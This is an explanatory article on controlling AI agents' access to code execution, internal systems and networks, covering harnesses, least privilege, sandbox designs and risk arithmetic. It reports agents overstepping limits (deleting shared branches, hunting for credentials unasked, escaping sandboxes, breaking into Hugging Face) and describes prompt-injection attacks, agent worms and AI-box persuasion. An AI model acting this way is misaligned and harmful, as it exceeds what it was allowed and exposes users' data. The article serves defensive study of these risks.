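# Human control over AI access to code execution, internal systems and outside networks

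## What an AI agent needs in order to act

An AI model such as Claude or GPT takes in text and produces text. To delete a file, look up a customer or send an email, another program has to act on that text. An AI agent is a model together with the software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, step after step. People control an agent's access by deciding whether that software may run code the model has written, which of an organization's internal systems it may reach, and whether it may connect to outside networks. They can make each of these decisions separately, and narrow or reverse it later.

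### How text becomes action

Developers give an agent its abilities as a list of tools. A tool is one operation that the software offers, such as running a command or reading a record, along with a description of the input it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies the input. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, receives the request, runs or refuses it, and returns the result. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

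The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's task and a list of tools. The model replies with one or more tool calls and a marker showing that it has stopped to wait for them. The harness carries out the calls, then sends the task, the model's reply and the results back to the model, which continues from there. If a reply contains no tool call, the model has either finished or stopped for another reason that the harness has to handle. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by this loop, describing agents as models that work on a user's behalf by repeatedly calling tools.

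The model receives a tool's description and its result, but never runs the tool's code itself. This separation matters for control because each action first exists only as data inside the harness, where a program can check it against a rule, show it to a person or drop it. The harness can return a refusal to the model the same way it returns a result, and the agent then usually tries something else.

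How much a developer sees before a tool call runs depends on where the tool runs. Most tools run on the developer's machines, so every call to them passes through the developer's program first. Anthropic runs web search, web page fetching and one kind of code execution on its own servers, where a single request can set off several searches or programs before any answer reaches the developer. A developer who uses those tools approves them once, by switching them on, and usually finds out afterwards what ran.

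The harness does more than pass messages. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) count tools, memory, permission boundaries and isolated places to run code among the harness's parts. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from changes to this surrounding software, with the model unchanged. An agent's power to do damage also depends on the harness, so the same model can be harmless in one harness and able to wipe a company's database in another.

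### The three access points

An access point is a place where people can allow, limit or refuse an AI's actions. The three most important are code execution, internal systems and outside networks, and each gives the AI a different ability.

Running code lets the model do things that none of its prepared tools can do. Fu and colleagues distinguish the tools that a harness supplies from the programs that an agent writes, runs and revises as it works. A tool for reading tickets can only read tickets, whereas a shell, the program that accepts typed commands, can do whatever the machine allows. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that people can inspect a phone app's code before installing it to find out what it needs, but an agent in effect writes many new programs during the job, so there is no fixed program to inspect.

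Internal systems (databases, email, code repositories, ticket trackers) give an agent both data and the authority to do things like issue a refund or change a record that others will rely on. Access usually requires a credential, which is a password, key or token used to prove who is making a request and what they may do. An agent that holds an engineer's token can generally do what the engineer can do, because the system checks the token, not who or what sent it.

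Outbound network access lets an agent open connections to systems outside its environment, so it can publish a file or place an order. Nobody can reliably recall data once it reaches a third party's server. Network access also lets in web pages and software that outsiders wrote.

Developers can grant code execution, access to internal systems and access to outside networks separately. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a large case, in which Anthropic set 1,000 agents to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent had a shell and a file editor inside its own sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code inside it can reach. The sandboxes had no internet access. The only channel out of each one led to a gateway, which passed requests to the model and to two shared systems, a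 code repository and a database. The agents could run nearly any code, but a classifier, here an automated checker that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, examined every command and file edit before it ran. The agents finished the proof in 28.7 hours.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to sandboxes without outside access, because the developers could build the proof software and its library into each one beforehand. Everyday programming often requires something from outside partway through.

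### A failing payment test

Suppose an automated test of an online shop's payment code starts to fail, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent needs a little of all three kinds of access. It must run the test suite (the project's full set of automated tests), read one ticket in the tracker where the company's staff record faults and requests, and download one software package, a bundle of reusable code published by someone else.

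Whoever set up the agent could have left out the shell, the tracker or the network. Once the agent starts, its first few tool calls might go as follows.

| Tool call | Access it uses | Who or what could refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test suite; the failing test mentions a ticket | Code execution | The engineer, if the harness asks first; a rule in the harness about permitted commands; the sandbox, for any file or program outside its limits |
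| Read that ticket, which recommends a newer payment package | Internal systems | The administrator who issues the credential; the harness; the tracker, if the credential does not cover the ticket |
| Download the package | Outside networks | The engineer; the harness; a network filter with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else refused |
| Edit the payment code to use the package | Files in the project | The harness; later, a colleague who reviews the change before it goes live |
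| Run the test suite again | Code execution | The same people and programs as for the first run |

The last row looks like the first but carries more risk, because the sandbox now runs a stranger's code as well as the company's own. The stranger's code has access to whatever files, credentials and connections the agent's environment holds.

Real harnesses do not check all five calls equally. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one approach, a mode of the company's coding agent in which a classifier replaces most requests for human approval. File reads run without a check, and so do edits inside the project, because people can review and undo those edits later. Shell commands, web fetches, connections to external tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine go to the classifier, unless the user has set a narrow rule allowing them. The classifier's instructions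 make an exception for installing packages that the project already lists as requirements. That exception does not cover a package that only the ticket mentions, which seems right, since no one in the story knows much about it.

### Least privilege and blast radius

Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, means that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues apply it to an agent whose user asks it to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for managing code, to say that the work is finished. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. By the same reasoning, the payment agent should be able only to read one ticket, fetch one package from one source and run the tests on invented customers.

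Nobody can write this list before the task is set, and the task can change afterwards. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. If the issue turns out to depend on another one, a helpful agent would read that too, but a strict list would stop it. Christodorescu and colleagues treat predicting the right permissions from a sentence of English as an open research problem. In the meantime, people have an obvious reason to grant more permissions than the job needs, because broad permissions don't interrupt the work.

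An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it holds. It depends on that access, not on how likely the agent is to misbehave. Suppose an engineer asks a payment agent to repair a test. If the agent's credential opens a single ticket, it can expose only that ticket. If it has the engineer's own login, it can read or alter every ticket the engineer can. If the test environment also contains the password for the live payment database, the blast radius includes customers' money.

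### Three causes of harm

The most common cause is a mistake. Anthropic describes two kinds. An agent may misjudge what an action will affect, or it may understand the goal but take more initiative than the user would have approved. The company's internal log has examples of both. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository, and the agent began deleting them from the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another user asked an agent to cancel a job, and it picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A third agent hit a login error and searched for other credentials without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger case, in which an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand running units of software and had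 queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

An attacker can also plant an instruction through prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or message that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. The payment agent is vulnerable when it reads the ticket, particularly if customers or contractors can write in the tracker. Christodorescu and colleagues describe such an attack on Cursor, an AI code editor. A malicious ticket led the agent to leak repository secrets and personal files such as cloud credentials. This was possible because the developer had either turned off confirmation for the tracker or let the agent run automatically, and because the agent could read files far outside the project it was working on. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend confining the agent to the directories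 involved in its current work.

Developers can't train models to ignore every instruction they come across while working, because an agent has to follow some of them, such as the documentation that explains how to use a tool. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the instructions an agent should follow from those it should ignore by where they came from and how far they change the task. Present-day agents have only poor ways to establish where an instruction came from.

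The remaining cause is misalignment, the term researchers use when an agent has an aim of its own that its operators did not want. A misaligned payment agent might repair the test and also use its shell and network connection for a project nobody assigned it. Anthropic evaluates each model for such aims before releasing it.

Anthropic responds to accidents, attackers and models with hidden aims by blocking the harmful action. An agent cannot misuse a credential it does not hold, whatever the cause would have been. The cause matters when people rely on a check that is only usually right. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, and observe that an attacker can exploit the other 1%. A 99% success rate might be very good against accidents, but an attacker can search for the exceptions, and a model pursuing a hidden aim might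 do so too.

The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, worries more about planted instructions than about accidents for a related reason. Willison imagines a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some extra files before running the test suite. The program that fetches them is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. The request looks normal because the user wanted the tests run. Willison doubts that any automatic check could catch this, and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That restriction would stop the payment agent from finishing its job, because it needs the package.

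### What people let agents do in late 2026

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of those surveyed, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten organizations would let an agent change a production environment, the live systems that customers use, without anyone checking its work. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

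Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests and started 25% of interactive sessions with those requests turned off. In August 2026, the company made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so many users no longer approve each action unless they ask to.

In a broader survey, the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes with no human approval. The question covered chatbots and older automation as well as agents, and the answers reflect what managers believe their teams are running, which may differ from what those systems can do.

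## Why granting access is a point of human control

Many of the managers in these surveys no longer review each thing an agent does. They still decide what it can reach, and some security engineers think that decision was always the better safeguard. Brooker (2026), who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, put the view into the title of an essay, *Agent Safety is a Box*. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

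1. A model affects the world only through what software or people do with its output.
2. People decide which software acts on that output.
3. Something the model cannot change can enforce the limits people set.
4. Limiting access costs little enough that people will do it.

If all four premises are true, people can limit the harm an agent does without knowing what it is trying to do. That would be valuable, because nobody has a reliable way to find out. Each premise is roughly true but has exceptions, some of them serious.

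### Limits, training and monitoring

An access limit restricts what an agent can do, regardless of how training has shaped its tendencies or whether anyone is monitoring it. For example, good training makes the agent that repairs the payment test less likely to look for the password to the live customer database, and a good monitor might catch it looking. If the password was never in the agent's environment, the agent can't find it there even if training and monitoring both fail.

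Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) gives some idea of how well the other two safeguards work. On one test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. The classifier that checks commands in Claude Code caught about 83% of the actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Both results are impressive, but neither safeguard is certain to work.

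An internal exercise in February 2026 shows more clearly how the three safeguards differ. A researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee launched Claude Code with it. The prompt included some ordinary setup steps and an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Its training did little to prevent this because the instruction came from its own user. A classifier that compared the action with the user's request would have found that they matched. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, either by keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them or by blocking the upload.

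Limits on access can also hinder monitoring. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Corporate security teams complained that their software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

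### Text that persuades

A model that can only write text can still persuade people to do things. People also copy commands from a chat window into a terminal on their own computers, where the commands run with the user's permissions and without a harness that could block them.

This worry is much older than AI agents. Around 2002, some people who expected AI to surpass humans proposed keeping it in sealed hardware, with one text channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, answered that such an AI would persuade somebody to let it out, and offered to demonstrate. In what became known as the AI-box experiment, Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and they talked in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeepers in the first two games both let the AI out, although holding out to the end would have earned them $10 and $20 respectively.

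The results of Yudkowsky's AI-box games are hard to interpret. Under the rules he wrote down afterwards, the AI player may not offer real money or win by a trick, and the gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, as long as the conversation continues. Neither player may ever reveal what they said. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought readers who saw the winning argument would tell themselves it would never have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking what happened, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Later games had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win in each role. Tuxedage also reported losing two other games, in one of which the gatekeeper stood to pay $750 for giving in.

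*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the same problem without the role-play and found considerable difficulties even with an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. One difficulty seems impossible to design away, because an answer is useful only if somebody acts on it, and through those actions the AI influences the world outside the box.

Still, the games tested a narrower situation than access control in a company. Yudkowsky's rules gave one gatekeeper sole power to release the AI, required that person to keep talking, and ruled out asking friends for advice. An organization can split the authority between several people, and Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as a variant worth trying. Most access limits also don't involve a conversation. A network filter compares an address with a list, and the agent's arguments don't affect the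 comparison. Persuasion can work on the person who edits the list, which is a reason to give that job to someone who isn't in the middle of a long session with the agent.

So the premise still holds, but it depends more on people than it first appears to, because an agent that works with a person can act through them by persuading them to do things.

### Who decides what an agent can reach

People make the first decision about an agent's access, but not necessarily the later ones. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied OpenClaw and three similar open-source agents, which people run on their own computers with access to files, email, calendars and online accounts. An agent of this type can extend itself by modifying its own code or by installing "skills", packages of instructions that sometimes include programs, from marketplaces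 that offer more than a million of them. Its abilities may therefore grow well beyond those the owner chose at installation.

Some companies have agents write the configuration of their servers and databases. A file that lists which accounts may read the customer table is itself a grant of access, so the agent in practice decides who can read that table unless an engineer reviews its draft before it takes effect.

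Giving an AI one kind of access can also give it another that nobody considered. Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 to test some virtual machine software in an environment that could not run it. The agent already had permission to change files in a GitHub code repository, which also let it use GitHub's test machines, so it ran the tests there. Willison had no objection and thought the solution was creative, but someone in another organization might have objected.

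Access is harder to control when a model can be downloaded. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a customer or withdraw a tool. Once somebody has downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, the developer can do neither, and only the person running the model decides what it can access. That person may want the agent to do harm. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that a downloadable model from 2025, in a harness built for the purpose, could break out of a sandbox and hack into most networks.

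The owners of the systems an agent connects to also control its access. An agent with a hostile owner still has to log in to a hospital or bank, which decides whom to admit. But the people who control these systems can be careless. In one of the 2026 incidents, an agent ran code on machines belonging to the cloud company Modal because a Modal customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet, unintentionally giving a stranger's AI access. Modal's own isolation held.

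### Enforcement the model cannot change

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson set three conditions for a trustworthy access check on mainframes whose users did not trust each other. The check must run on every access, with no way around it. The programs it controls must be unable to alter it. It must also be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, since otherwise they have no reason to believe it meets the other two conditions. Security engineers call a mechanism that meets all three a reference monitor.

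*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) put these ideas into design principles that engineers still use. Among them are checking every access to every object and keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Another is to require explicit permission for access, so that the system refuses anything nobody has thought about.

Pirch and colleagues apply this tradition to agents. They compare the model to an untrusted user of a shared computer, and the software around it to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what each user's programs can access. The comparison explains why some popular safeguards are weak. Many people write rules into an agent's standing instructions, such as a rule never to touch the live database. Pirch and colleagues count these rules as suggestions, because only the model applies them and text it reads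 later can override them. In all four agents they tested, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming messages, so anyone who took over the message-processing code could interfere with the file access controls.

A sound check can also run too late. Claude Code used to read a project's settings at startup, before asking the user whether to trust the project, and those settings could contain commands to run. After researchers reported the problem, Anthropic changed Claude Code to ask first. In Anderson's terms, the check had not covered every access, because some code ran before it.

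A classifier that examines commands before they run only partly meets the old conditions. It sits outside the agent, which is an improvement on a rule in the agent's instructions, but it is also an AI model, and nobody can analyze it completely. Willison distrusts even fixed lists of command patterns considered safe, and would rather limit the process that runs a command, on the assumption that the command can do anything the process is allowed to do.

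Modern systems are worst at meeting the condition that the check be small. Operating systems and virtual machine software run to millions of lines of code. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that design flaws let people get around the intended limits, and that "no complete method" existed for keeping such flaws out of large general-purpose systems. There still isn't one in general use. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorsed a tester's finding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine will not contain an agent that is good at hacking, because it exposes so much code to attack.

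That finding means a virtual machine can't be relied on for complete isolation, but the flaws are not spread evenly. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products had held up, and that the part that failed was a network filter the company had written itself. The standard software had survived years of attacks before AI agents existed. Pirch and colleagues likewise think that well-known operating system techniques would fix many of the weaknesses they found, though they regard some abilities of these agents as insecure by design.

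Developers can also reduce what the check has to handle correctly, as Anthropic did with the gateway in its Fermat project. Engineers can examine one narrow gateway far more thoroughly than a general connection to the internet. A limit fails if the agent finds a flaw before the engineers do, and agents are getting better at finding them.

### The cost of saying no

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That level of access had since become routine, and it made the company's developers more productive. Anthropic's explanation is that better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do kept growing with the agents' abilities and access. Agents had also started doing the work of a person or even a team, so restricting them meant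 giving up more work than before.

This is a reasonable account of a sensible business decision, which makes it awkward for the argument. The limit moved without anyone at Anthropic having to be reckless, because each increase in trust justified some more access. The company knows the risks about as well as anyone, and the October survey suggests that other organizations have also been granting more access.

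Kapoor and Narayanan are the best-known proponents of the view that society can manage AI much as it has managed earlier technologies. They favor controlling what agents can do over relying on them to behave well. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

The pressure is even clearer among private users. Pirch and colleagues say OpenClaw spread rapidly because it is convenient and takes little to set up. Security-focused versions offer fewer features. People kept installing OpenClaw even after it had accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in about six months.

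Limiting an agent's access sometimes makes it both safer and more convenient to use. When Anthropic put a sandbox around Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made harmless. Companies also occasionally give up a lot to prevent harm. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the possible damage too great, although it expected to release models of similar ability more widely once defenses had improved.

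Even so, this looks like the weakest of the four premises. Engineers can repair a faulty filter, but whether a company keeps it on after a competitor has switched its own off depends on incentives, and better filters solve only part of that problem.

### Rare failures in many runs

The case for limits gets stronger as people use agents more. Suppose that an agent fails seriously once in every 10,000 runs, and that a company runs it 50,000 times. The expected number of serious failures is 50,000 ÷ 10,000, or five. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of them fails is

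(1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.7%,

so the chance of at least one failure is about 99.3%.

If better training cut the failure rate tenfold, the company would expect 0.5 failures on average and still have a 39% chance of at least one. To bring that chance below 1%, it would need an agent that fails about once in five million runs. Testing could hardly establish such a rate, because the company would need around 15 million test runs without a failure to be 95% confident of it, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Finding out what a credential gives access to would take much less work.

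With this many runs, the total damage depends heavily on how bad each failure can be. Suppose a failure would cost $10 million, but a limit caps the damage at $1,000. Five failures would then cost at most $5,000 instead of $50 million.

That comparison assumes a perfect limit. A fuller version allows for the chance that the limit itself fails:

expected damage = N × p × [(1 − q) × C + q × U]

Here N is the number of runs and p is the chance that the agent fails in any one of them. C is the damage if the limit holds, U is the damage if it doesn't, and q is the chance that the limit doesn't hold when the agent fails. With the figures above and a q of 1%, the expected damage is about $505,000. The limit removes 99% of the expected damage, but almost all of what remains comes from the rare cases in which the limit doesn't hold.

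The assumption that runs are independent is also wrong. Copies of one model have the same weights, and often the same instructions and tools, so text that misleads one copy will probably mislead the next. In Anthropic's exercise, for example, the same prompt succeeded 24 times out of 25. If the model's failures had been independent and occurred once in 10,000 runs, that result would have been practically impossible.

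In an extreme case, all 50,000 runs read the same software manual, there is a one in 10,000 chance that somebody has planted an instruction in it, and every run would obey. The expected number of failures is still five, but the chance of any failure drops from 99.3% to 0.01%, so the company will almost certainly see none. If the manual does contain a planted instruction, all 50,000 runs fail together, and a cap of $1,000 on each allows a loss of $50 million. Real deployments lie between the two cases, so a company that wants to cap its total loss needs limits on what all its agents can do together, such as a ceiling on their combined spending, as well as a limit on each one.

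### Whether sandboxing is enough

Failures can also spread from one agent to another, which is a central concern of *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who tries not to work on AI, describes the essay as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. The essay starts with incidents from that year in which agents under test at several AI companies reached outside systems.

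In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes agents that each ran in their own sandbox but shared a store of software packages, where they could leave instructions for each other. Those instructions changed the behavior of the agents that read them. Green argues that personal assistants are in much the same position, because different people run them separately but they all read email, Slack messages and shared documents. A message that takes over one assistant and gets it to pass the message on would be a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass such messages on, and adds that nobody had yet seen such a worm in the wild.

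Anthropic staff ran into a mild version of the problem after their exercise with the stolen credentials. They posted the successful prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

The worm makes the first premise less reassuring. When another agent reads a model's text, the text can set off actions without persuading anyone. A sandbox limits one agent's files and connections, but it doesn't protect against a message that the agent is allowed to send and other agents are allowed to read. People can still limit those permissions, but the assistants are useful largely because they read and send messages.

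This is one reason to think that safety must depend partly on alignment, the effort to give models the aims their developers intend. The formula for expected damage gives another. A well-behaved agent lowers p because it fails less often, and lowers q because it does not look for gaps in the limit. An agent with a hidden aim might raise both, so a q measured on ordinary accidents would be too low. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested Claude models on routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful placed outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though once there they misbehaved far less often than earlier models had.

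People disagree about how much to rely on alignment for safety. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers have mostly treated the 2026 incidents as failures of alignment, and security practitioners as failures to take basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan lean toward the security view. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and that extra work on control now does more good than extra work on alignment. They still consider control an unsolved problem, and expect it to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in it.

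Some safety researchers are less hopeful because they expect agents to learn to reason covertly. If that happens, monitoring will become less effective first, since it depends on what people can see. A network filter would still work the same way, but the engineers maintaining it would have less warning that an agent was looking for a way through.

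## Permission to run code

An engineer who lets an agent run the payment tests has several choices to make: which machine and user account the code will run under, which files it may read or change, which programs it may start, and how much time and memory they may use. If the engineer doesn't choose, the computer's default rules apply, and on a laptop those usually let the code do anything its user could do.

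The choice of machine largely determines how bad a failure can be. A developer's laptop holds the source code of unrelated projects and keys for logging in to other machines, while a new server holds only what someone copies onto it. The choice of account also matters, because operating systems attach permissions to accounts. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands on Windows under accounts created for the purpose. A firewall can then block internet access for those commands but not for the developer.

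Reading and writing need separate rules, since reading can expose a secret and writing can destroy work. The environment also needs its own time limit. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on company servers, recommends a new sandbox for every session, because a reused one can carry contamination from one user's work into another's.

People sometimes give an AI permission to run code without realizing it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes four failures that the company's security testers kept finding, one of which is tools that can run arbitrary code. For instance, a tool might draw charts by running whatever program the model sends it.

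### Checking a command by its text

Many harnesses compare each command with a list of patterns or show it to a person for approval. Suppose the agent asks to run `npm test`, a common way to start the tests in a JavaScript project. Anyone who approves this command also approves the instructions it runs from a file in the project. The agent may have edited that file a minute earlier, and the instructions can start hundreds of other programs.

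NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says that inspecting commands before they run is insufficient because the harness can't see or control the programs those commands then start. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, add that hostile code can rename a forbidden program or supply its own version.

Text patterns can also fail without an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a Claude Code user can use a text pattern to exempt Docker commands from the sandbox, but the pattern won't match a script that starts Docker internally. This mismatch is safe because the script stays in the sandbox. If the pattern were used to block Docker, the same mismatch would let the script run.

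Operating systems can enforce limits more reliably because a program can't open a file or start another program by itself. It has to send the kernel a request, known as a system call, which the kernel can deny. The kernel applies the same check to every program, whatever the original command looked like.

Ubuntu's manual page *Landlock* describes a Linux feature that lets any process, meaning a running program, restrict itself and any processes it later starts. A harness can start a process, restrict it, and only then let it run the agent's command, so the command and everything it starts inherit the restrictions. Anthropic writes that such a boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run".

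Wiesen's first Windows prototype for OpenAI lacked this kind of enforcement. It blocked internet access through settings that many programs check before they connect. This stopped a lot of ordinary traffic, but a program could ignore the settings, and some non-malicious ones would have. Wiesen considered that too risky and switched to the separate accounts and the firewall.

Checks on the command itself are still useful inside the boundary. The kernel can confine the agent's writes to the project folder, but a person or a classifier has to judge whether the user wanted the agent to delete everything in that folder.

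### Kinds of isolation

Engineers have four main ways to isolate code, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. The start-up times are approximate figures from Wang and Zheng.

| Kind of isolation | Shared with the host machine | What a flaw in the shared part exposes | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system limits on a process | The whole kernel, and usually the user's files and programs | The whole machine | 6–30 ms |
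| Container | The whole kernel, and any folders someone shares | The machine and every other container on it | 300 ms |
| gVisor | The parts of the kernel that gVisor itself relies on | The machine, but with fewer places to look for a flaw | 200 ms |
| Small virtual machine | The software that simulates the hardware, and any shared folders | The machine and its other virtual machines | 100 ms |

Linux has three main features for limiting a process. Namespaces give it a private view of the machine, such as one with no network. Seccomp makes the kernel reject chosen system calls, and Landlock restricts the files a process can open and the network ports it can use. macOS has a comparable system called Seatbelt. These limits suit a laptop because the agent can still work in the real project with the developer's tools.

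Process limits break some software. Docker and most database clients don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic's usual remedy is to exempt the command, which then runs with the user's full access.

A container has its own set of files, which the developer has to build and maintain. The code inside can't access the host's files unless someone shares them. The container still uses the host's kernel, and as *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts it, "a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them".

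gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the host's kernel. The second kernel handles system calls itself, so the code has much less contact with the real one. NVIDIA prefers this to sharing the kernel fully, but considers it potentially weaker than a virtual machine. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection and about 20–40% to the cost of sequential file reads. The agents spent 500–3,000 milliseconds waiting for each reply from the model, so the network delay hardly mattered. Slower file access could matter more to a programmer's build tools.

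A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs code on its own complete kernel. An attacker who finds a flaw in that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker must also find a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware. Schneier's warning about off-the-shelf virtual machines was that they have a lot of this software to attack. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its cloud customers' code, has less because it simulates very few devices. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker as the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine.

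The ranking isn't exact. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but leaves open whether Seatbelt is weaker too, because the answer depends on the attacks considered. The ranking also doesn't match startup speed, since the microVM in the table starts faster than the container. A delay of 300 milliseconds on each command would noticeably slow an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, but the agent can avoid repeating the delay by keeping one environment for the whole session.

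Inconvenience is a bigger obstacle to sandboxing. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 (38%) ran a sandbox, while 35 had never used one. Of the 33 who had used one, eight complained about network connections, eight about having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven about sharing files. The survey was informal, and some respondents were recruited from Prasakis's contacts. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandboxes may well be rarer among other users.

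OpenAI rejected a virtual machine for Codex on Windows for similar reasons. Microsoft offers a disposable one, but Wiesen wanted Codex to work directly in the user's project with the user's tools. Microsoft's virtual machine also isn't available on home editions of Windows.

### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to put tighter process limits on an agent's code without the set-up that containers and virtual machines need. It requires no administrator rights. Sandlock gives Landlock the rules that can be set before a program starts, such as which folders it may read, and the kernel enforces them from then on. Other decisions depend on what the program does while it runs, such as which address it tries to reach. For those, the kernel pauses the system call while a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox, decides whether to allow it. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor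 can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the request.

Consulting a supervisor creates a risk that a program will change its request after the supervisor has approved it. To prevent this for network connections, Sandlock's supervisor copies the request, checks the copy and carries out the copied request itself.

The harness can also tighten the rules partway through a job. Wang and Zheng give the example of installing packages, which needs the network, and then running tests, which usually doesn't. The harness can withdraw network access when it sees the test program start. Wang and Zheng warn that a program's name is only a signal, so it seems safer to run the tests as a separate stage that never has a network connection. Sandlock also supports separate stages with different limits, and it can hold back an agent's file changes until someone decides to keep or discard them.

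On an ordinary workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run it. A Redis database handled 75,200 write requests a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without it, while Docker reached about 76% of the unconfined speed. Sending small network messages through the supervisor increased the round trip from 20 microseconds to 55, which makes no practical difference to an agent that waits a second for each reply from the model.

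Wang and Zheng also ran ten tests of Sandlock's limits, and all ten gave the intended result. Sandlock blocked reads and writes outside the permitted folders, a connection to an unlisted address, and attempts to exceed caps on processes and memory. It allowed the actions that the policy permitted. The tests included open violations of the policy but no attempts to get around the limits.

The design is not meant to protect against flaws in the kernel or deliberate attempts to exhaust the machine's resources. Its memory cap, for example, is adequate for buggy code but weaker against hostile code. Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM where hostile users share a machine.

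### Docker's agent sandboxes

Docker runs coding agents in microVMs. Its *Isolation layers* describes five barriers between the agent and the developer's computer. The first is the virtual machine, which Docker relies on enough to give the agent administrator rights inside it. Network traffic must pass through a filter on the host, and a separate mechanism keeps credentials outside the virtual machine.

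Programmers often want an agent to build and start containers with a program called Docker Engine. An agent that controlled the engine on the developer's computer would have full access to the developer's environment, so each virtual machine also has its own engine. This protection doesn't cover connectors, the programs that link an agent to other tools and data, when they run on the developer's computer.

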